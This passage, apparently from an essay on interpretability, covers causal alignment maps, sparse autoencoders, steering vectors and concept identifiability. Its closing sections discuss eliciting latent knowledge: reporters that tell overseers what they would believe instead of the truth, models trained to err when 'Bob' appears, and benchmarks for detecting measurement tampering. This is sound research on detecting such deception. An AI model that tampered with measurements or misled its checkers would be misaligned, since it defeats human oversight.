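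Redundancy matters more for controlling a network's estimate of a writer's happiness than for reading it. If the network stores the same estimate in two places, an engineer can read either copy, but overwriting one may have no effect. The engineer would then be wrong to conclude that the overwritten copy had nothing to do with happiness. In the small system, setting A to 0 while X is 1 leaves the output at 1, because B is still there. Researchers have seen something similar in language models, where deleting a component sometimes fails to change the behaviour because others compensate.

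### Alignment maps that fit anything

In most networks a single neuron responds to several unrelated things, and a concept may be spread across many neurons. Researchers therefore look for new coordinates in which it is separate. An *alignment map* φ is an invertible function that turns a layer's activations *h* into such coordinates. To swap a variable between two runs, a researcher applies the map to both sets of activations, copies the relevant coordinates from the source to the base, and maps back:

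h′ = φ⁻¹(φ(h_base) with the chosen coordinates of φ(h_source))

*Distributed alignment search* learns the map by gradient descent, adjusting it until the network's outputs after each swap match the algorithm's. The original version allowed only rotations of the activations.

The definition of causal alignment doesn't require this restriction. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that the test is nearly uninformative without it. If the map can be any invertible function, then under fairly mild assumptions every algorithm for a task aligns perfectly with every network that performs the task.

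The result relies mainly on two of the assumptions. Different inputs must produce different activations in every layer, so that no information about the input is lost. Every layer must also have, for each possible output, some activations that produce it. The map can then act as a huge lookup table. It identifies the input from the activations, computes the algorithm's variable, and stores the result in its own coordinate. After a swap, it sends the altered coordinates to activations that make the network give the output the algorithm requires. The map therefore does all of the algorithm's computation, and the network contributes little besides a way of producing outputs.

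The remaining assumptions are that the possible inputs can be listed one by one (as strings of text can), that the network has enough layers and neurons to match the algorithm's steps, and that it solves the task. In experiments, the last assumption turned out to be unnecessary.

Sutter and colleagues tested language models from the Pythia family on sentences that name two people, one of whom gives something to the other. The model has to name the recipient. The candidate algorithm has a single variable, which records the order of the names. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task. Yet a flexible nonlinear map aligned the algorithm perfectly with untrained models of every size, whose weights were still random. For the largest model, a sufficiently complex map gave nearly perfect alignment at every stage of training, although the model only began to solve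 the task after about 3,000 steps.

In a small network that compared pairs of inputs, where a variable appeared to be located depended on the type of map used to find it. With rotations, two of the algorithms were easy to find in the early layers and much harder in the third, so a researcher might have concluded that their variables were located early in the network. With nonlinear maps, accuracy was nearly perfect in all three layers.

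Philosophers encountered a similar problem decades ago. According to Geiger and his co-authors, early accounts held that a physical system carries out a computation if there is some mapping between the system's states and the computation's states. Many philosophers came to see such accounts as too permissive because of a series of "triviality arguments".

The theorem is about which maps exist, and a map that exists may still be impossible to learn. A third algorithm for the small network, which stored the first input, stayed at about 50 per cent accuracy with every kind of map. More tellingly, a map that Sutter and colleagues trained on sentences with some names failed on sentences with other names, as a lookup table would be expected to. Testing a map on cases unlike its training cases is therefore a natural safeguard, although a map that passes could still fail on cases that nobody thought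 to include.

### What a linear map assumes

A researcher who restricts the map to rotations or other linear functions removes the lookup table but assumes the *linear representation hypothesis*, that each concept corresponds to a direction or a flat subspace of the activations. A researcher who swaps individual neurons without any map makes the stronger assumption that neurons themselves are the natural units.

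The evidence for linearity is mixed. In the experiment with names, linear maps became accurate at about the time the largest Pythia model learned the task, as we would expect if they detected something the model used. Sutter and colleagues found this suggestive but could not turn the intuition into an argument. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so even they may do part of the task. Other researchers have found networks that store some information nonlinearly. The dilemma in the title of Sutter and colleagues' paper is that if happiness were stored this way, a linear search could miss it, while a nonlinear search could find it even in a network with random weights.

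*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that linear maps can also find things that aren't there. Its example is a hypothetical language model that chooses correctly between "is" and "are". An added neuron records whether the subject of a sentence is a man (−1) or a woman (+1). Nothing in the model reads this neuron, so it doesn't affect the output.

Suppose the model also has a direction for grammatical number, where singular subjects have the value −0.5, and that it writes "are" whenever the value is above zero. A sentence about one man then has the values (−1, −0.5), and a sentence about one woman has (1, −0.5). Suppose an alignment map treats the diagonal between the two directions as a single coordinate. Swapping this coordinate from the woman's sentence into the man's adds 1 to both values and gives (0, 0.5), so the model writes "are". Swapping it the other way gives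 (0, −1.5), so the model writes "is". To someone who looks only at these swaps, the model seems to make verbs plural for women.

In this example the ordinary output reveals the illusion, because the model still writes "is" after "the woman". The illusion would be harder to notice if the concept and the behaviour normally went together. A model might represent that a writer is happy but produce cheerful replies for some other reason, such as the exclamation marks in the text. A map that joined the direction for happiness to the direction that drives the replies could make the representation of happiness look like the cause of the replies. Sutter and colleagues report that distributed alignment search finds such *parasite features* in real models, on verb agreement and two-digit addition, with linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. They conclude that matching an algorithm under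 intervention is necessary but not sufficient for a faithful explanation.

What counts as a variable is also ambiguous, which is a more basic problem. In the example with four inputs, we could describe the algorithm by whether the first two inputs match and whether the last two match. We could also replace the second variable with the final answer, because once we know the first variable, we can work out either of these from the other. Geiger and his co-authors show that any such invertible change of variables gives another causal model that agrees with the original, provided that interventions are translated too. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that this agreement does not show where each variable is represented. To find a location, the researcher must also require each variable to have its own separate part of the network. Even then, the location may not be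 unique. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) observes that several alignment maps can connect the same network with the same algorithm.

### Why sparsity might single out a dictionary

The methods so far need someone to propose a variable. Sparse autoencoders try to discover the variables from the activations alone. A *sparse autoencoder* rewrites each activation vector as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions. In a common version, an encoder computes how strongly each entry is present, and a decoder adds the entries up:

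z = ReLU(W h + b)
ĥ = D z + c

The columns of *D* are the dictionary, and ĥ is the reconstruction. Training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ |zᵢ|

The first term penalises reconstruction errors and the second penalises using many entries. A version called TopK keeps only the *k* strongest entries, so it doesn't need the second term. The dictionary usually has many more entries than the layer has neurons, because researchers suspect that networks pack many concepts into a layer and use only a few at a time.

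Without the second term, any rotation of a dictionary would do equally well, as in factor analysis, but sparsity can single out one dictionary. Suppose that every text is either happy, with activations (1, 0), or formal, with activations (0, 1), but never both. A dictionary with these two directions needs one entry per text. If we rotate it by 45 degrees, every text needs both entries, so the original dictionary is sparser. As in independent component analysis, this works because a rotation would change the distribution of the data.

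Hillar and Sommer's *When Can Dictionary Learning Uniquely Recover Sparse Data from Subsamples?* (2015) proves that a dictionary is unique up to order and scale if every data point is an exact combination of at most *k* entries, any 2*k* entries are linearly independent, and the data include enough examples of every combination of *k* entries. The result covers only rival dictionaries of the same size that also use at most *k* entries for each point. *On the Theoretical Understanding of Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders and Beyond* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) derives identifiability conditions for sparse autoencoders. The true features must be extremely sparse, and the autoencoder must have enough hidden units.

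Human concepts may not be that sparse, and they don't occur in every combination. Suppose that 60 per cent of the texts are happy and informal, and that the other 40 per cent are formal thank-you letters by happy writers, with activations (1, 1). The dictionary with separate directions for happiness and formality needs 1.4 entries per text on average. A rival dictionary that contains (1, 0) and (1, 1) needs only one:

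| Text | Entries with separate directions | Entries in the rival dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Happy and informal (60%) | Happiness | "Happy and informal" |
| Happy and formal (40%) | Happiness, formality | "Thank-you letter" |
| Average number of entries | 1.4 | 1 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct the activations perfectly, but training favours the rival. Its first entry looks like a happiness detector because it is active only when the writer is happy, but it is inactive on every thank-you letter. An engineer who used it as a pointer to happiness would miss 40 per cent of the happy writers. Researchers call this *absorption*. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the known failure modes of sparse autoencoders, along with duplicated features and features that change with the random seed.

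### How far dictionaries agree

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained autoencoders on the same activations of the same language model and changed only the seed, which set the random starting weights. For a dictionary of about 131,000 entries, trained on one layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30 per cent of the features appeared in both runs. They saw the same pattern in several layers of three language models. Autoencoders with the penalty on total activity were more stable across seeds than the TopK version, even at the same sparsity.

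Unlike the differences between networks in the previous section, this disagreement comes entirely from the method of describing the language model, since the model was the same in every run. The other 70 per cent of the features could still be meaningful, just as two maps of a city might divide it into different districts and both be accurate. But a feature for happiness that appears in one dictionary and not in the next is weak evidence that the model itself represents happiness as a unit.

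The size of the dictionary also matters, and no size is obviously correct. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) moved entries from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. Some entries improved the reconstruction, which showed that the smaller dictionaries had missed information. Others could only replace existing entries. The researchers then trained a second sparse autoencoder on the dictionary entries and found that many could be broken down further. For example, an entry for Einstein broke down into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

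A small dictionary may therefore leave out a concept, while a large one may divide or combine it. An engineer could find one entry for happiness in a small dictionary, and separate entries for happy letters, happy songs and happy endings in a larger one. All of these entries could be useful, but she couldn't tell from either dictionary which level of detail people had in mind when they asked for happiness.

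Some researchers have tried to make dictionaries more consistent. Song, Muhamed and colleagues matched the entries of independently trained dictionaries and measured how similar the matched pairs were in a 2025 position paper, *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*. With suitable choices of architecture and training, TopK autoencoders reached an average similarity of 0.80 on language model activations, where 1 would mean identical dictionaries. This is more consistent than Paulo and Belrose's result suggests, but the two numbers measure different things, since the average can be 0.80 even if many entries have no good counterpart. Also in 2025, Fel and colleagues proposed *Archetypal SAEs*, which build each dictionary entry from a weighted average of real data points. This kept the entries close to the data and made the dictionaries of vision models more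 stable.

Consistency is easier to achieve than correctness. In the example with thank-you letters, every run could settle on the same rival dictionary and miss the same happy writers. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites earlier work in which sparse autoencoders found features that look interpretable in transformers with random weights. So neither stability nor a plausible label shows that a trained network uses a feature. An engineer would have to change the feature and see whether the network responds as expected.

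### Many vectors steer the same behaviour

The most common way to change a concept in a language model is to add a *steering vector* to its activations. An engineer might subtract the average activations for gloomy texts from the average for cheerful ones, and add the difference whenever she wants cheerful output. If the output becomes more cheerful, she may think she has found the model's direction for happiness.

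But a single measure of success leaves most of the vector undetermined. Suppose she scores the output by the log-odds of cheerful words against gloomy ones. For small changes, adding a vector *v* raises the score by about

g · v

where *g* is the gradient of the score with respect to the activations. In a layer with 4,096 entries, she can add to *v* any vector perpendicular to *g* without changing this effect. The vectors that work equally well therefore fill a flat space with 4,095 dimensions. In the previous section's example, where the embedding has one entry for happiness and one for formality, adding (1, 0) makes the text one unit happier, and so does adding (1, 1). Only someone who also checks the formality of the output can tell the two apart.

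Specifying more of the desired behaviour narrows the choice of vector. At the last layer of a language model that meets the diversity condition, two different vectors always have different effects on the probability of some token, so a complete description of the desired predictions would leave only one vector. Nobody has such a description, because it would have to cover how a happier version of every text should continue. In earlier layers, even a complete description might leave more than one vector, because later layers may discard part of the change.

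*Parasite Features* defines a steering direction more strictly. The output must have a given property whenever the activation vector lies far enough along the direction, and must lack it whenever the vector lies far enough the other way. If this had to hold for every conceivable activation vector, at most one direction could qualify. For any two different directions, some vector lies far along one and far back along the other, so its output would have to both have and lack the property. But an experiment tests only a limited range of activations, and many directions can meet the definition within that range.

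A direction that steers well also need not represent the concept in the model's own processing. Sutter and colleagues report directions in pretrained models that change whether a verb is singular or plural but do not distinguish singular from plural inputs. Similarly, adding a direction for cheerfulness could make the model write cheerfully even if the engineer could not use that direction to detect whether the user is happy. A pointer to happiness needs to detect happiness more than it needs to produce cheerful text.

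### Reporting every explanation that fits

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes that if several explanations pass every test, a researcher can report all of them. The title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. Because the standard analysis they used did not correct for the large number of comparisons, it found regions of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions.

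The paper treats an explanation as a simplified model that answers questions about the network, such as what it would output if a certain activation were set to zero. The researcher has to state which questions matter and how often (μ), which explanations she will consider (E), and how she measures a wrong answer (D). The error of an explanation *e* is then its average over the questions:

L(e) = average over q of D(the network's answer to q, the answer from e)

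The task is identifiable if only one explanation in E has the lowest error, apart from differences that the researcher has declared harmless. Otherwise, the researcher should report all the explanations that tie or, with limited data, all those that the evidence cannot exclude. In the system with two copies of X, a researcher who had only deleted nodes should report that either pathway is sufficient, not that she has found the circuit. If at least one explanation in E answers every question correctly, including any new ones, then new questions can remove explanations from the set but cannot add any.

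The paper also recommends running the same analysis on networks that cannot contain the mechanism, such as copies with random weights. In one test, linear probes read the sentiment of film reviews from every layer of BERT, an older language model, much better than chance. But at no layer did they do significantly better than probes on the same layer of 100 randomly initialised copies. Random weights still give different words different activations, so a probe can learn which words are positive even if the network has not been trained. A comparison with chance alone would have suggested that BERT had learned to represent sentiment, but the probe results do not separate what it had learned from what was already in the words. Such a check needs only twenty random copies for a test at the usual 5 per cent level.

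Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, asked whether two auditors would file the same report under the European Union's AI Act if they explained the same model with the same software but chose different reasonable settings. The model was GPT-2 small, and the task was again to name the recipient of a gift. He varied seven choices, including the method of deleting components, the measure of success and the threshold for keeping a connection, and took every option from published software. Of the 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit and therefore a claim about the model.

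Two randomly chosen combinations led to different claims 73 per cent of the time. The most common claim (41 per cent) was that the behaviour depends on many components, mainly in the early layers. The next most common (28 per cent) was that it depends on a few components, mainly in the late layers. Random seeds hardly mattered. The measure of success was the most influential choice, but fixing it reduced the disagreement only to 59 per cent.

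Redundancy might explain this, if the circuits were different routes to the same function. Mahale tested this and found that the circuits' functions matched barely more than chance would predict. The median pair of circuits also shared only 4 per cent of their connections, but differences in size alone can make the overlap small, and the circuits ranged from ten connections to ten thousand. A circuit of ten connections that lies entirely inside one of a thousand shares only 1 per cent of the combined total with it.

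Comparing circuits of the same size is fairer. When Mahale did this and asked only whether a circuit lay mainly in the early, middle or late layers, disagreement fell to 27 per cent, against 38 per cent for random circuits of the same sizes. The method therefore finds something real, but two careful auditors would still often disagree about where it is. The exact numbers may not carry over to other cases, because this single-author study tested one small model on one task, and more than half of the combinations produced no circuit.

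### Does the explanation have to be unique?

Méloux and colleagues consider the pragmatic reply that an explanation might not need to be the only correct one, as long as it lets people predict and control the network. Physicists, for example, use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions. Researchers who defended distributed alignment search against the charge that it produces illusions similarly argued that the method lets them predict and manipulate the model's behaviour, even if it uses pathways that are normally inactive.

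I find this persuasive when the explanations make identical predictions. If an engineer wants to know whether a user is happy, and two internal variables always agree, she can read either one. But most of the explanations in this section agree only on the inputs and interventions that someone tested. The alignment maps that worked for familiar names failed for new ones, and the dictionary entry for happiness failed on a thank-you letter. An engineer who takes the pragmatic view therefore still has to know how far the agreement extends. She can find out by testing the explanations on cases where they disagree, but then someone has to decide which one is right.

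## Can human labels single out the intended concept?

People can settle such disagreements by labelling examples. An engineer who wants to find a model's variable for happiness can collect texts by happy and unhappy writers and look for whatever distinguishes them. The theorems about generative models address a harder task, recovering every latent variable behind the data, which requires enough variation in each one. She needs only data in which happiness varies in a known way, and the other variables can stay mixed together.

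### Filtering a collection instead of running experiments

Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Interpretable Concepts*, turn this idea into a theorem. They assume that the data have a representation *z* in which each simple concept corresponds to a direction *a*. The texts that have the concept to degree *b* are those for which

a · z = b

Points with the same degree of a concept form a flat slice of the space, called an affine subspace, and different degrees give parallel slices. A compound concept such as "small and red" needs one equation for each part. The mixing function only has to be differentiable and injective.

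The researcher needs an unfiltered collection and several filtered ones. To filter for happiness at level 2, for instance, people estimate how happy each writer is, with some random error, and keep the texts that seem to be at about that level. If *q* is the distribution of the error, the filtered collection has the distribution

p(z | filter) ∝ p(z) q(2 − a · z)

Filtering is much easier than intervening because it does not require changing a writer's mood. The original distribution p(z) can also take any form, so happiness may depend on politeness or on anything else. Many of the theorems that use auxiliary variables do not allow this.

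A small calculation shows why filtering works. Suppose that the errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation 1, and write *h* for happiness. Filtering at level 2 changes the log-probability of each text by −(h − 2)²/2, plus a constant. This tells the researcher how far the writer is from level 2, but not in which direction. Filtering at level 0 changes the log-probability by −h²/2, plus another constant. The difference between the two is

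−(h − 2)²/2 + h²/2 = 2h − 2

The effect of the mixing function cancels, as in the iVAE proof. If another model explains the same collections by assuming they were filtered for a single concept with errors of this kind, its version of happiness can differ only in scale and zero point.

*Concept Modulation Models* (Yi, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows that such log-ratios play the same role in several older identifiability proofs. It also shows that two models that agree on the observed collections can still disagree on a new one, such as texts filtered at level 5. They agree on the new collection only if the map between their latents also turns one model's log-ratio for that collection into the other's.

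Rajendran and colleagues need *n* + 2 datasets to identify *n* simple concepts. One design that works has a filtered collection for each concept, another filtered for all the concepts at different levels, and the unfiltered collection. Five concepts therefore require seven datasets, even in a thousand-dimensional representation that would take about a thousand datasets to recover in full. The concepts must have linearly independent directions. They are then identifiable up to order, scale and shift, but directions that no filter affected remain ambiguous.

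Rajendran and colleagues checked the theorem on synthetic data and then applied the idea to LLaMA, a family of language models. They assumed that LLaMA already represents truth linearly, as earlier experiments had suggested. An existing method makes a model more truthful by adding a fixed steering vector to its activations. They replaced the vector with a matrix so that the change could depend on the activations. In preliminary experiments, the matrix improved results on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The improvement is evidence for the steering method, but the experiments did not test whether the theorem's assumptions hold in a language model.

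One of those assumptions, that the errors in people's estimates are independent of everything else about the text, matters especially for human labels. Suppose people mean to filter by happiness but consistently overestimate the happiness of polite writers, and so filter by happiness + ½ × politeness. The theorem applies to whatever people actually filtered by, so the collections identify this blend as firmly as they would have identified happiness.

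### Comparing classes

Zheng, Xie and Zhang (2025), in *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts*, present a method that needs only the class of each observation. It doesn't assume that concepts are linear or require anyone to estimate degrees. The method was inspired by children, who can learn what a shell is by noticing that turtles have one and sharks don't.

For example, suppose thank-you letters involve both happiness and formality, birthday cards involve only happiness, and contracts involve only formality. Comparing thank-you letters with contracts isolates happiness, and comparing thank-you letters with birthday cards isolates formality. Zheng and colleagues prove that, for any two classes, the concepts that only one class involves can be separated from all the concepts that the other involves. Among the models that fit the data, their method selects one with the fewest links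 between classes and concepts.

Separating every concept that varies between classes requires a condition called *structural diversity*. For each concept, there must be a group of classes in which exactly one class involves that concept and the other classes together involve all the remaining concepts. The three kinds of document meet this condition for happiness and formality. Under this condition, the concepts are identifiable up to their order and a separate invertible transformation of each. Many earlier theorems require at least 2n + 1 classes for *n* concepts, but this one does not.

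The condition fails when classes overlap too much. If every breed of dog barks and is furry, comparing breeds cannot separate barking from furriness. The comparisons can still isolate concepts that differ between breeds, which is useful because real data rarely meet the condition for every concept. Happiness and smiling are hard to separate because few classes of photograph involve one without the other. They also violate the assumption, shared by the theorem and the iVAE, that concepts are independent given the class.

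Zheng and colleagues tested the method on synthetic data and five collections of images. On pictures of clothes, it found latents that changed the sleeve length of a pullover or the heel height of a boot. However, people named these latents afterwards, by looking at how the pictures changed as each one varied. On photographs of faces, some concepts remained entangled.

### Transferring a name

*Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2023) studies when this kind of naming is justified. It treats the human as a second observer. The machine turns an observation of the world into its own representation, and the person turns the same observation into a vocabulary of concepts. The person's concepts need not match the real causes of the observation. For example, biological processes make an apple ripe, but most people who look at it think about how red it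 is.

In their account, a representation is *aligned* with the person's vocabulary if she can transfer her names to the machine's variables without changing their meaning. Imagine that she has a knob for each of her concepts and a display of the machine's variables. She turns the happiness knob and watches which variable moves. She can safely call that variable "happiness" if two conditions hold:

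1. It does not change when she turns the other knobs and leaves happiness where it is.
2. Its average value always rises with happiness, or always falls.

The first condition is equivalent to disentanglement, which this account treats as insufficient. A variable that depends only on happiness could still be high for both ecstatic and miserable writers and low for everyone else. It would meet the first condition, but nobody could use it to tell ecstatic writers from miserable ones. The second condition rules out this case but still allows a change of units or a nonlinear scale. Several of the machine's variables may share a name, as long as each tracks the same concept.

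Training on correct labels doesn't guarantee the first condition. Marconato and colleagues describe a network that learns the shape and size of a small figure from fully labelled pictures where the figure is always in the centre. When researchers move the figure towards one of two corners, they can predict which corner better than chance from the shape and size variables alone, so information about position has leaked into those variables. Similarly, a happiness variable could match every label in its training data and still change with the formality of a text.

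If a model has already separated the right variables, matching them to names can take few labels. *Sample-efficient Learning of Concepts* (Fokkema, van Erven and Magliacane, 2025) gives a method that uses a small set of labelled examples to find the machine variable that best predicts each concept. The number of examples needed for its guarantee grows only logarithmically with the number of variables. The simplest version of the guarantee requires the correlation between any two variables to be below about 0.07, so it would not cover happiness and smiling, but in experiments the method also worked with stronger correlations.

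They tested it on two models trained to recover ten latent variables from simulated data. For the better model, the method assigned 3 per cent of the names wrongly with ten labelled examples and none with twenty. For the other model, an iVAE, it assigned 56 per cent wrongly with ten examples, 20 per cent with a hundred and 2 per cent with a thousand. With 10,000 examples every name was correct, but the matched variables explained on average only 28 per cent of the variation in the concepts, because extra labels improve the choice of variable for each name without changing the variables themselves.

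### Labels that reach a concept only through a task

Often nobody labels the concepts at all. People label the outcome of a task, and hope that the network will learn the intended concepts because the task depends on them. Suppose a network has to decide from voice messages whether the speaker is happy. One part reads the transcript and reports whether the words are cheerful (c₁). Another part listens to the tone and reports whether the speaker is being ironic (c₂). A fixed rule says that the speaker is happy if exactly one of these is true:

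happy = c₁ XOR c₂

A sincere speaker with cheerful words is happy, and so is someone who complains ironically about having won the lottery. The engineers train the network only on labels for happiness. It could learn both concepts backwards, so that c₁ means "gloomy words" and c₂ means "sincere":

| Message | Intended c₁, c₂ | Both negated | Happy, by either version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere celebration | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | Yes |
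| Sincere complaint | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | No |
| Ironic celebration | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | No |
| Ironic complaint | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | Yes |

Every label is the same, so a million more messages would not reveal the mistake. If the engineers later used c₂ to filter out ironic messages, they would delete the sincere ones instead.

In *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023) call such solutions *reasoning shortcuts*. They study neuro-symbolic systems, in which a neural network extracts concepts and a logical rule turns them into a decision. In their main example, a car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. The network can make every decision correctly while classifying pedestrians as red lights. If engineers reuse its concepts in an ambulance that is allowed to ignore red lights in an emergency, the ambulance could drive into a pedestrian.

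They also show how to count the shortcuts. Let *g* stand for the true values of the concepts in an example, β for the rule, and α for a function that turns the true values into the network's values. The number of functions α that fit the training data perfectly is

Σ_α 1{β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data}

Here 1{…} equals one if the statement in brackets is true and zero otherwise. The formula assumes that each observation determines the true concepts and that those concepts determine the label. One of the functions it counts is the intended one, and the others are shortcuts.

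In the example with voice messages, there are four kinds of message. For each kind, two of the four possible pairs of values give the right label. There are therefore 2⁴ = 16 functions that fit, of which 15 are shortcuts. The same formula shows how much various remedies would help:

| What the engineers have | Functions that fit |
|---|---|
| Happiness labels, but no ironic complaints in the data | 32 |
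| Happiness labels for all four kinds of message | 16 |
| The same, plus both concept labels for ironic celebrations | 8 |
| Happiness labels, plus a second task of spotting ironic celebrations | 4 |
| Happiness labels, plus a requirement that different kinds of message get different values | 4 |
| Happiness labels, with c₁ computed only from the words and c₂ only from the tone | 2 |
| The same separate inputs, plus one correct label for either concept | 1 |

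The requirement for different values arises if the network also has to reconstruct the message from its concepts. Separate inputs remove every shortcut except the double negation, which a single concept label then removes. These remedies work well partly because the example is small. A real system might have hundreds of concepts, and its inputs are seldom so easy to separate.

Marconato and colleagues found shortcuts in their experiments even with large, unbiased datasets, and found no remedy that worked in every case. Since shortcuts come mainly from the rule, they affect many architectures. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025), an overview, traces them to four causes: the rule, the range of training examples, the training objective and the functions that the network can learn. It concludes that finding effective remedies without expensive labels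 remains an open problem.

One way to reduce the expense of labelling is to spread a few labels across many concept values. In *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025), the network classifies inputs by comparing them with labelled examples called prototypes, and the number of remaining shortcuts depends on which concept values have at least one labelled example. Another approach is to have the system detect the ambiguity. For example, engineers can train several networks to learn different concepts that fit the same task. If the networks give different answers about whether a message is ironic, the engineers know that a label would be useful there.

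The problem is worse if the network must also learn the rule, as in many *concept-based models*, which predict an outcome from a layer of supposedly interpretable concepts. In the example with voice messages, 168 combinations of concepts and rule would fit all the labels, although some only rename the intended concepts. In *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025) worked out conditions under which both the concepts and the rule are identifiable. Existing methods often failed to meet these conditions in practice, even when combined with several remedies.

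### Labels that record what people believe

Labels for the concept itself remove many of these shortcuts, but only if the labels are correct. Someone who labels a speaker as happy is recording her belief about him, which may be wrong. The vault example of Christiano, Cotra and Xu illustrates this difference between fact and belief with two reporters, one that describes the diamond and one that describes what a person watching the video would believe.

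More labels of the same kind cannot favour the truthful reporter over the reporter that predicts human belief. The two fit the labels equally well if every label is correct, and the second fits better if people are sometimes mistaken. Suppose that people label 10,000 videos and that a hidden trick fools them in 1 per cent of the videos. The truthful reporter's answers differ from 100 labels, while the other reporter's answers match every label, so training would favour the wrong reporter. The same thing happened with the polite writers, where the filtered collections identified the quantity that people had judged.

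The engineers could get a different kind of label by staging thefts, feeding a false picture to the camera and then opening the vault to see whether the diamond is there. These labels would rule out a reporter that predicts the beliefs of someone who only watches the video. But a reporter that predicts the beliefs of someone who also opens the vault would still fit, and it would be wrong if a thief had left a convincing replica. The engineers could then bring in a jeweller. Each improvement in the labels makes the remaining errors rarer, but it helps only with tricks that somebody can eventually detect. Christiano and his co-authors were concerned with AI systems that might understand events much better than any person who checks them.

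They therefore looked for other reasons why training might favour the truthful reporter. Simulating a person's beliefs sounds complicated, so engineers could penalise reporters that are complex or need a lot of computation. However, if the predictor's concepts are very different from ours, translating its state into human terms might be more complicated still. They also considered penalising inconsistent answers, but a reporter that simulates a person with consistent beliefs could pass that test too. For each proposal, they could describe a situation in which it would fail. These are worst cases, so they don't show how often training would produce the wrong reporter in practice.

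### Looking for truth without labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to avoid human labels altogether in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. Their method, contrast-consistent search, uses the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. It takes a question and produces two versions of it, one that ends with "yes" (x⁺) and one that ends with "no" (x⁻). A linear probe on the language model's activations then gives each version a probability *p* of being true. Training minimises

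[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min[p(x⁺), p(x⁻)]²

The first term penalises the probe if its two probabilities don't add up to one. The second prevents it from answering 0.5 every time. Before training, the researchers average the activations of all the "yes" versions and subtract that average from the activations of each one. They do the same for the "no" versions, so that the probe can't just detect the last word. Across six models and ten datasets, the probe's answers were on average about 4 percentage points more accurate than the models' own.

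This result was encouraging because there is no obvious reason why a probe trained without human labels would reproduce human mistakes. But the loss is not defined in terms of truth. If a probe fits it perfectly, so does the probe that gives the opposite answer for every statement, much as negating both concepts left the XOR labels unchanged. Someone still has to decide which answer means "true", though one reliable label is enough.

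*Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) identifies a larger problem. A probe can reach zero loss by tracking any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it contains the letter *z*. It gives the "yes" version a probability of 1 and the "no" version a probability of 0 when the question has the property, and reverses the two when it doesn't. These answers are always consistent and confident, so the loss is zero. The paper also proves that reversing a probe's answers on an arbitrary set of questions, which is an XOR of the answers with an arbitrary property, doesn't change the loss.

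A linear probe can't represent every such property, because it can use only information that the activations encode linearly. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out that truth is usually the easiest consistent property to find. Farquhar and colleagues tested this by adding distractions to the prompts. When they added one of two irrelevant words at random to questions about film reviews, the probe often learned which word was present instead of whether the review was positive. When they added the opinion of a character called Alice, the probe often learned her opinion, which is also consistent because she does not think a review is both positive and negative.

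This is similar to the problem with the vault. "What a typical person would say" is another property that gives nearly consistent answers, and a model trained on human writing is likely to represent it. The experiments show that consistency alone won't exclude this property. However, they made Alice's opinion unusually prominent, so they don't show how often a probe would find human opinion in ordinary text.

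*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) is one of several later attempts to separate what a model represents as true from what it has learned to say. The researchers trained models to make systematic mistakes whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt, then trained linear probes on prompts without the name and tested them on prompts with it. The best probe recovered 89 per cent of the gap in performance between truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75 per cent when the test questions were harder than those used to train the probe. This suggests that simple probes may track truth rather than a model's habitual output, even when the training labels fit both. But the researchers had added the mistakes through brief extra training. A model exposed to human misconceptions throughout its training might store them differently.

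*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) is closer to the vault example. Each example has several measurements, such as sensor readings, that are meant to show whether something happened. The labels are reliable only when nobody has tampered with the measurements. A method has to distinguish real successes from cases where tampering made every measurement positive. Several methods beat simple baselines on most of the four datasets, but none fully solved the problem.

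*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) returned to consistency. Its algorithm searches for labels that don't contradict one another and that the model can predict from each other. In tests of mathematical answers, truthfulness and helpfulness, fine-tuning on these labels worked as well as fine-tuning on correct labels and better than fine-tuning on labels from crowd workers. Mutual prediction is a stronger requirement than consistency between a statement and its negation, because the model will poorly predict labels for a property that has little to do with how it organises a topic. But this requirement favours whatever concept is most salient to the model. When the researchers wanted the algorithm to find an arbitrary preference for poems that mention the sun, it failed.

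Correctness is probably the most salient way to sort answers to arithmetic questions, but popularity might be just as salient on questions where most people share a misconception. Researchers can tell the two apart on a benchmark because they already know which answers are right. They cannot do so for questions that nobody can check, which is where they most need a pointer to the truth.

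## Are there concepts that every good model of the world must contain?

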